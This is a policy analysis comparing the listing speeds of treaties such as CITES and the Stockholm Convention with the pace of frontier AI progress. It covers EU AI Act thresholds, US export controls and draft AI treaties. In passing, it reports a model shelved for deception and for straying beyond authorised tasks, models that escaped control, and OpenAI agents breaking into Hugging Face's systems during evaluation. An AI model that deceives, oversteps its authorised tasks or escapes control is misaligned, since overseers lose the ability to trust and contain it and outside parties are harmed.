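The ECI shows no break of that size, partly because loss leaves out the later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since offered another hypothesis, which is that models differ in how well they use long answers.

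It is also possible that OpenAI was only catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had saved up all at once. If so, the fast period could soon end. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. The data cover one company, so they are better evidence that the pace can jump than that the whole field is now moving seven times faster.

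Developers can also slow down. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the public waited only about a month longer for a new model.

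Longer delays are possible if developers agree on them. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki for companies to set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But as Lorica notes, a limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress might resume from a higher starting point once the limit was lifted.

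## How far does AI move while a treaty list is being changed?

At the recent pace, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises about 10 points in the time CITES takes to list a species, and about 77 in the time the Stockholm Convention normally takes to control a chemical. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, the record holder in November 2026, scored 48 points more than GPT-4 did in March 2023. If a government had nominated GPT-4 for control on the day of its release, the control would have become binding in 2024 on the timetable of the UN drug treaties, in March 2026 under CITES and probably in late 2028 under the Stockholm Convention. Such delays matter more for a list of named models, which goes out of date within months, than for a description of a chip, which can stay accurate for years.

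### Lags measured in new models

The table divides each nomination-to-binding lag by two intervals. One is 52 days, the median gap between models that set a new ECI record from September 2024 to June 2026. The other is 130 days, the median time for the record to rise by at least five points. The last column assumes a rise of 14 points a year. No published study gives these ratios, which are calculated from the figures above with a month counted as 30.4 days.

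| Regime or case | Lag (days) | New records | Steps of five points or more | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions (Azhar) | 63 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| CITES | 251 | 5 | 1.9 | 10 |
| UN drugs, 1961 treaty | 322 | 6 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Anti-doping (meldonium) | 365 | 7 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Montreal adjustments | at least 427 | 8 | 3.3 | 16 |
| UN drugs, 1971 treaty | 502 | 10 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Chemical weapons (Novichoks) | 600 | 12 | 4.6 | 23 |
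| Stockholm, shortest normal path | 1,644 | 32 | 13 | 63 |
| Stockholm, median | 2,009 | 39 | 15 | 77 |
| Stockholm, PFHxS | 2,344 | 45 | 18 | 90 |

AI capability can rise substantially during even a purely administrative step. The Stockholm Convention's depositary usually takes seven months to send its notice, and in that time the ECI record rises by about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

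The table understates how long a CITES listing takes because it leaves out the wait for the next conference. With that wait included, a listing takes 26 months on average, during which frontier AI advances 30 ECI points. The same adjustment gives 19 points for a drug under the 1961 treaty, so the drug system then ranks ahead of CITES.

The Stockholm rows are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the rate of 14 points a year comes from 21 months of data and the Stockholm median, 66 months, is more than three times as long. Epoch AI judged possible growth curves mainly on how well they predicted the next six months, and never tested them more than twelve months ahead. Other rates are also easy to defend: models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and the record has risen by about 22 a year since October 2025. These rates give 33 and 121 points over 66 months, but 4 and 15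 over a CITES listing, so it is much safer to convert the shorter lags into points.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has doubled about every 129 days. At that rate, it would double 15 or 16 times in 66 months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach nearly 300 working years, an implausible result that is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend that far.

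Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring the size of a leap in AI requires a scale on which one point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Ten points gained at the level of GPT-4 and ten points gained today may therefore be very different amounts of progress.

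A ten-point difference is far too large to be noise. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Even with a three-point gap, Epoch puts the chance that Astra is the more capable model at 99% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### If a government had nominated GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Suppose a government had nominated it for listing the same day, and each treaty body had handled it like one of its own items, without objections or deferrals.

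- **UN drug treaties.** WHO's committee would have reviewed GPT-4 in October 2023, and the Commission would have voted in March 2024. If the last steps had fallen on the same dates as in 2026, the listing would have become binding on 29 May 2024 under the 1961 treaty or on 25 November 2024 under the 1971 treaty.
- **CITES.** The previous conference had closed in November 2022. GPT-4 would have waited until the conference in Samarkand in late 2025, and the listing would have become binding on 5 March 2026.
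- **Stockholm Convention.** The review committee would have screened GPT-4 in October 2023. It would have considered the risk profile at the meeting covered by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), and the possible controls at the meeting of 29 September to 3 October 2025. That is nearly five months after the 2025 COP closed, so the decision would fall to the next COP, which the Stockholm Convention has scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City. If the depositary took the median 207 days to send its notice, the listing would become binding on 23 November 2028. The fastest notice so far would bring that forward to August 2028.

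The table also includes the chemical weapons procedure, which takes about 373 days if no state objects and doesn't depend on an annual meeting. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, where GPT-4 scores 126.2.

| Procedure | Binding date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, no objection | 21 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | Mixtral 8x7B (118.0) |
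| Drugs, 1961 treaty | 29 May 2024 | GPT-4o (128.8) | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) |
| Drugs, 1971 treaty | 25 November 2024 | o1-mini (136.6) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.1) |
| CITES | 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) |
| Stockholm | 23 November 2028 | unknown | unknown |

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model in the data to score higher than GPT-4, on 23 July 2024. Under the 1961 drug treaty, the control would have become binding eight weeks before that release. Under the 1971 treaty, it would have become binding four months after.

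The eight weeks are well within the margin of error, though. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored only 121.9. Meta's earlier Llama 3-70B passed that score on 18 April 2024, six weeks before the binding date. So the answer depends on which version of GPT-4 the government had nominated.

Most of the delay under CITES comes from waiting for the nomination deadline. If the process had started when GPT-4 was released, the control would have taken effect 1,087 days later, and 836 of those days would have been spent waiting for the June 2025 deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the day the control would have taken effect, and by then anyone could download a model that scored 22 points higher than GPT-4. The postal procedure, if no party objected, could have bound states in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 still had the highest score and no open-weight model was close, but CITES parties seem to use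 it rarely.

On the Stockholm calendar, GPT-4 would still be almost two years from control in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index from Epoch's, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 as the best closed model on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1. If Epoch's trend continued until November 2028, the record score on its index would be near 200.

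GPT-4 is a favourable case for a treaty, because it held the record for almost a year and open-weight models took 16 months to pass it. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, held the record for 47 days. Even if it had been nominated on its release date and had not had to wait for a conference, a control added at the speed of CITES would start only on 30 December 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If that model really matches Claude Fable 5.1, which scores four points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, the control would be eight weeks too late.

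### When is a listing fast enough?

A listing can work only if it becomes binding while its description still covers what the parties meant to control. Where copying matters, it also has to become binding before anyone can download an equivalent model:

lag < useful life of the listing

lag < open-weight lag

These are minimum conditions. A listing that takes eight months and goes out of date after nine meets the first condition but is useful for only one month. The open-weight condition is also lenient, because the open-weight lag starts when a company releases a closed model, while the treaty's lag starts only at nomination. Any time governments spend deciding whether to nominate an item reduces the few months available to list it.

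The open-weight lag is uncertain. Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 rests on a lenient test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average is six months. The lenient test probably explains most of the mismatch between the four-month lag and the 8-point gap. Raschka measured a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out, and 175 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

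The lag also varies by skill. Barry puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

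These estimates run from two to seven months, while CITES takes a little over eight. Of the regimes in the first table, only the UN sanctions list is fast enough to add an item in that time. Even if it moved as fast as CITES, a control proposed on the day a closed model first reached GLM-5.3's cyber level would have taken effect one to two months after the open-weight version caught up.

A late control can still be useful. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ones. A treaty could help defenders prepare by requiring companies to report new capabilities early. But AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once a model's weights are public.

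### How long four kinds of listing stay useful

If the parties list **a named model** because it is the most capable one, the listing is out of date as soon as another model beats it. Between September 2024 and June 2026, no model held the ECI record for more than 104 days, and the median was 52. Only the sanctions list changes at close to that speed. A name may also cover several versions of a model, since Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025. If the parties are instead worried about one set of weights, perhaps because someone has stolen them, the description stays accurate indefinitely. The listing is then like that of a single molecule, and it comes too late only if the weights are copied first.

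The parties could list models by **capability level**, for example by controlling every model at least as capable as GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. The listing would cover later, stronger models automatically, so its description wouldn't go out of date. But it would soon cover much more than the frontier. By the middle of August 2026, at least 40 more models from ten developers had scored 150 or higher. One was the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released 256 days after GPT-5, which is almost exactly as long as a CITES listing takes. If the parties wanted to control every model that capable, a listing at CITES speed would have taken effect at about the time Kimi K2.6 was released. If they wanted to single out a handful of exceptional models, the listing would have lost its purpose well before the end of its first year.

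**A training-compute threshold.** A limit such as 10^26 operations is a fixed number, but its meaning changes as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the meaning shifts by a factor of 6^t in t years. The table shows how many operations would be enough, on the binding date, to match what 10^26 achieved at nomination. (The last column is for the chips discussed below.)

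| Lag | Factor (6^t) | Operations that match a 10^26 run | Capacity still in chips made before nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, 251 days | 3.4 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 53% |
| Drugs, 1961 treaty, 322 days | 4.9 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45% |
| Novichoks, 600 days | 19 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 22% |
| Stockholm median, 66 months | 19,000 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 0.6% |

The parties have to decide how large a shift they can accept. If they consider a threshold out of date after a tenfold shift, its useful life is log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. CITES and the 1961 drug treaty would meet that limit, and the 1971 drug treaty would just miss it. At the slower growth rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, just under twofold a year, a tenfold shift takes about 44 months. The Novichok listing would then have been fast enough, but the shortest Stockholm path would still be ten months too slow.

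Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. One of them, Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN suspects that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous.

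Vladimir Nesov replied there that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all, so the largest may well have used more. Both can be right, since a threshold may cover the strongest model at its release and still miss a smaller training run that matches it a year later.

**Physical hardware.** A chip doesn't change after it leaves the factory, and nobody can download one, so the open-weight condition doesn't apply to it directly. But a list of existing chips covers a smaller share of computing capacity as new ones are made. AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If total capacity grows at the same rate and nobody retires old chips, the share from chips made before a nomination falls to 53% in the time a CITES listing takes, and below 1% in the time a median Stockholm listing takes. A listing that describes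 chips by their performance would cover the newer ones too, and could stay useful for much longer.

Software still limits what a hardware control can do. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. A chip list meant to control who can run today's most capable models is therefore useful for at most about a year. CITES can add an item within that time with only four months to spare, and the 1961 drug treaty with only six weeks. A chip list may be the least sensitive to delay and still be the wrong tool for a particular danger.

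### Is the comparison fair?

One objection to this comparison is that chemicals don't change while a committee reviews them. Lindane was the same molecule in 2010 as when governments nominated it in 2005, so the slow listing allowed years of further exposure but was still correct when it came. The Stockholm procedure wasn't designed for items that change during review, so dividing its lag by the time between AI models judges it on a task it wasn't meant to do.

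This is a sound defence of the Stockholm Convention, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to copy the procedure for AI. Some treaties do have to deal with new variants of the substances they control, including new nitazenes and relatives of the Novichok nerve agents.

The drug treaties are good evidence about evasion but poor evidence about steady growth in capability. Drug makers change a molecule mainly to escape a ban, and the new version need not be any stronger, so listing drugs faster may only provoke the next variant sooner. AI developers release better models whether or not a treaty exists, so AI would keep improving during a review even if no developer tried to evade the list.

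A stronger objection is that the number of new models doesn't matter if the rule is broad enough. A single listing for models above a certain level would cover all 39 new records in 66 months. Broad listings exist and seem to work, as with China's ban on whole families of synthetic cannabinoids. The "new records" column is therefore largely irrelevant to any treaty that doesn't list models by name.

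But governments still have to agree on the broad wording, and someone has to interpret it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/633* (2015) proposed listing PFOA "and its compounds". Three years later, the Stockholm Convention's *Recommendation by the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee to list perfluorooctanoic acid* (2018) covered PFOA, its salts and "PFOA-related compounds". Regulators still had to work out which substances were related, and IISD reports that the review committee kept updating its indicative lists for PFOA and PFHxS.

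Broad wording can also need correcting, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to narrow their control on intrusion software. Even small corrections can meet resistance. When the parties to the Stockholm Convention reopened the listing of UV-328, many stressed that this must not become a precedent, according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*. An AI rule that gets broader every month, as more ordinary models pass its threshold, would probably need correcting much more often.

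Governments could also list a capability before any model has it. For the control to be binding when the first such model appears, they would have to nominate a level above the current record by the number of ECI points shown in the first table. That is about 10 points at the speed of CITES, 12 to 19 in the drug system and 77 at the Stockholm median. Ten points seems feasible. Nobody can describe what a model 77 points above today's record could do, and if Lewis is right about the scale, that distance has no fixed meaning.

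Some AI developers want to set limits in advance like this. Pachocki proposed doing so for pretraining loss. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Such agreements between companies could avoid much of the delay of a treaty, though they would bind only the companies that joined.

AI progress can also come in large jumps. AISI reports that two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, both in April 2026. A single release can therefore make a control too late, even if it had seemed early.

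Evidence is the harder problem for early listing, because review committees need proof of harm, or at least of likely harm, and little exists for something new. At its January 2021 meeting, the Stockholm committee struggled with UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2021) linked to the question of how to assess newer, little-studied chemicals. A capability that no model has yet shown would be even harder to assess, because there would be nothing to test.

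The 1961 drug treaty avoids part of this problem. Its test is whether a new drug resembles a listed one in abuse and harm, so the committee can use evidence about the older drug. An AI treaty could use the same test for a model that closely resembles one already under control. The test would help much less with the first model to show a new kind of dangerous ability, because there would be no older model to compare it with.

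## How quickly do existing and proposed AI rules update their own lists?

The European Union can change the computing threshold in its AI Act in about four months, but it appears never to have done so. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after the release of one of them, and allowed them back 19 days later. The main international instruments on AI, a Council of Europe convention and a UN scientific panel, have no control list to update. Among draft treaties, the quickest design lets a technical body change the thresholds itself, so governments give up their vote on each change.

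### The EU's 10^25 presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

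The threshold works like the description of an item on a treaty's control list, so new models that meet it are covered without a nomination. The lag for each model is at most 14 days, and it can be negative because a company that plans a large enough training run has to report it before the run ends. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument.

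This works only if companies count their operations honestly. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Outsiders can't easily check them either. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of Anthropic's training runs were usually too high.

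The presumption also misses some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable but needed only about a quarter as much computation, so it falls below the EU's threshold.

### Designation and alerts

The Commission can close such gaps by designating a model individually, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. This alert is the Act's closest equivalent to a nomination. Member states have no formal right to start the process.

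The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class (European Commission, *Article 90*). The alert has to set out the facts and the reasons. It also needs a simple majority of the panel's members to support it (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The panel has 60 members (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), so an alert takes 31 votes. The Commission may then investigate, but it has no deadline for doing so. By contrast, the Executive Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention has to respond to a proposal within 90 days.

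Setting up the panel took longer than most listings under the faster treaties. The Commission published the panel's founding act on 10 March 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported, and appointed the members about 15 months later, in June 2026. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so nobody could send an alert during the rules' first ten months.

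By its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, the panel had helped to write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped control, and had begun to plan its work on cyber risk and other dangers. The Commission's account of the meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no alert. There is no sign of a designation either, so neither procedure has a measurable lag. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had moved the criteria for designating models down the Commission's list of priorities.

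After the Commission designates a model, its developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changes hands three or four times in six months, so the model could be well behind the frontier before its developer can argue that it is no longer exceptional.

### Four months to change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the 10^25 figure when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It does so by a delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes under a power granted by the EU's legislature. The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts named by the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this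 by another three months. The act can take effect sooner if both say before the deadline that they won't object.

The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Adding that gives the minimum lag from a published draft:

28 + 92 = 120 days, or about 212 days with the extension

At recent rates, the ECI record rises by about 5 points in 120 days and 8 points in 212 days. Over the same periods, the computation needed for a given capability falls by factors of 1.8 and 2.8.

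The procedure is fast because silence counts as consent, as it does in the shipping treaties. To block a delegated act, opponents need a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Either the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power altogether, and the revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published.

But the Commission has to decide to make a change. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The legal text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission seems not to have changed it since. By early December, 240 days had passed since that report,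 twice the length of the minimum procedure. As with CITES, most of the delay comes before anyone makes a formal proposal.

EU lawmakers also had an opportunity to change the 10^25 threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act, but they left it alone and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). The final regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date of adoption. Powers that the regulation added to the Act run from 27 July, apparently the day it took effect. That makes 250 days from proposal to binding date, one day less than for a CITES listing.

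The full legislative amendment was surprisingly quick, given that the original Act took more than three years. Lawmakers had a deadline, because most of the Act was due to apply on 2 August 2026. They were also relaxing duties that companies and governments found hard to meet, which is probably easier to agree on than a new restriction.

### Up or down?

One reason for the inaction may be that there are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, when few models had reached it. Many models now pass it, so the threshold should rise if its purpose is to single out the few most advanced models.

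If the threshold is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold annual rate of improvement, training methods have become 216 times as efficient in three years (6^3), so a capability that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would need about 5 × 10^22 today.

Article 51 doesn't settle this. It requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware lets more companies afford large runs, which is a reason to raise it if the list is to stay short. A treaty with a similar clause would have the same problem. Its drafters would have to state what the threshold is for, since a faster procedure wouldn't solve the problem.

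Bertuzzi points out that a moving threshold also makes the law less predictable. A training run can take months, so a company could start one below the threshold and end up above it.

### Recall without listing

The Commission also has powers that don't depend on changing a list. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine companies, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can also restrict a model in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. The Commission could use these powers as a provisional control while a longer assessment continues.

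In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson said it could recall models "in extreme cases". In November it was still collecting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the open letter Uuk describes was urging it to go further, up to fines and removal from the market.

An order would also take time because, as Cornelißen explains, the Commission normally has to hold a structured dialogue with the company first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The dialogue protects companies from a hasty ban and may resolve the problem without one.

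Testing was also slow to start. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Access to Anthropic's model came three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That delay is longer than most models have held the ECI record.

### Model weights on the US export control list

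The United States added AI model weights to its export control list in January 2025 and abandoned the control before any company had to comply with it. The rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, 118 days after publication, the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

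US law exempts export controls from the usual rule-making procedure, so the department could publish a binding rule without first asking for comments. The next administration could drop the rule just as easily because of the same exemption.

Supporters argued that an adversary with the weights of an advanced model could use it for weapons or cyberattacks, and that nobody could get the weights back once they had left the country. Critics, including the chipmaker Nvidia, said the rule would hold back American companies and help their foreign competitors. The Trump administration added that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. Most of these complaints concerned the limits on chip exports. The control on weights was withdrawn with the rest of the rule, so its withdrawal is little evidence of whether a list of model weights could work.

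The rule exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published open-weight model, so the list would have shrunk as open-weight models improved, without anyone amending it. A treaty could use the same approach to remove controls that no longer serve a purpose, if its members could agree on how to compare two models.

### Three days to withdraw, nineteen to restore

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. No treaty procedure imposes or lifts controls this quickly. The parties to the Stockholm Convention took 17 months to bring a small correction for UV-328 into force.

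The same month, an executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, because it forced Anthropic's withdrawal and got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

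The best argument for early access is that testing can begin before release. If officials find a dangerous ability two weeks before launch, a control can be in place on the first day, before there are any copies or customers. Thirty days of testing after release would use up much of the 52 days that a model typically holds the ECI record, which is when a control on the leading model matters most.

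The main objection is that nobody outside the government can tell what it is testing for. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, it is hard to know whether the mistake in June was to withdraw the models or to restore them. A company also has little chance of finding out in court, because the export control law excludes most judicial review.

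Sudden withdrawals also harm users. Cornelißen cites the June episode as a warning to European developers that a model can disappear quickly, and advises them to build software that can switch to another model.

Export controls let one government act quickly, but only against companies under its jurisdiction. The Commerce Department couldn't have withdrawn a Chinese open-weight model in the same way.

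### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but has no annex of controlled systems. Each party must consider for itself whether some uses of AI call for a ban or moratorium.

Adding a list would mean amending the main text. An amendment takes effect about a month after every party has accepted it, however long that takes. Under that rule, the Kigali Amendment would still not be in force anywhere, because 22 parties to the Montreal Protocol had not ratified it after ten years.

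In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue. Neither body can add a model to a control list or impose binding rules on states.

Still, the panel has shown that an international group of experts can assess an AI incident quickly. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assessment, announced in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), took a few months at most, while the Stockholm Convention's committee needs at least 28 months for a chemical. The comparison is inexact because the panel published an unedited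 advance version about one incident and didn't have to recommend a legal control.

The brief also raises a problem for any list of models. The panel found that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents, which are systems that use a model to act on their own. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can access and how closely people supervise them, but a threshold based on training computation treats them the same.

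Some governments want a stronger body. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international organisation to monitor AI safety, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Monitoring would provide evidence faster, but states would still have to decide separately on any control. The US government has resisted international regulation, though EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make an agreement more likely.

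### How draft AI treaties would change their thresholds

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. A technical body can revise these thresholds without a new round of ratification.

The draft needs such a procedure because its monitoring threshold, 10^22 operations, is a hundredth of its ban threshold, 10^24. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would improve a hundredfold in log 100 / log 6 = 2.6 years, or 31 months. A developer could then use a run near the bottom of the monitored range to match one just above the ban when the treaty began, and a run at the 10^24 limit would achieve what had taken 10^26 operations. The shortest Stockholm path, at 54 months, would be too slow. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which should slow the improvement if states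 enforce it.

The table shows how far a threshold's meaning would shift under different ways of revising it, again at the sixfold rate. The 30 days for a technical body acting alone is an assumption.

| Who changes the threshold | Lag (days) | Shift in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Technical body alone | 30 | 1.2 times |
| EU-style delegated act | 120 | 1.8 times |
| Chemical weapons procedure, no objection | 373 | 6.2 times |
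| Amendment with ratification, as for Kigali | 808 | 53 times |

The last row is closest to the framework convention that Villalobos and Maas propose, if states leave the thresholds to later agreements that each need ratification. States could avoid the delay by putting the thresholds in an annex with its own quick procedure. A convention without such an annex might be easier to sign, but its first real limit could be years out of date by the time it took effect.

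### What the fast procedures give up

The main differences between the existing rules are who decides and who can check the decision.

| Rule | Who decides | Time | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, new model above 10^25 | No decision needed | 0–14 days | Company can argue for an exception |
| EU, designation of a model | Commission | No deadline | Reassessment after six months; EU courts |
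| EU, new threshold | Commission | About 120–212 days | Parliament or Council can block it; EU courts |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Commerce Department | 3 days after release | Little judicial review |
| Council of Europe convention | Every party | No upper limit | Each party can refuse |

The EU gives up fewer checks than the United States does to update its rules quickly. A delegated act binds all 27 member states without a vote in each national parliament, but national experts see it first and a company can challenge it in court. Keeping these checks adds a few months. That delay seems acceptable for a change to a general threshold, which affects many companies and is rarely urgent. It would be too long for a model that has just shown a dangerous ability, and the American approach has an advantage in that case.

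Giving an international body the same power would be hard. The Commission and the Commerce Department can act quickly because legislatures have already given them authority over the companies concerned. A treaty body would be telling governments what to allow on their own territory, and those with large AI industries would probably demand a veto or an opt-out. Under the Stockholm Convention, a listing is still mostly effective if a few countries opt out. With AI, a single country with enough data centres could train the model that the others had agreed to prevent.
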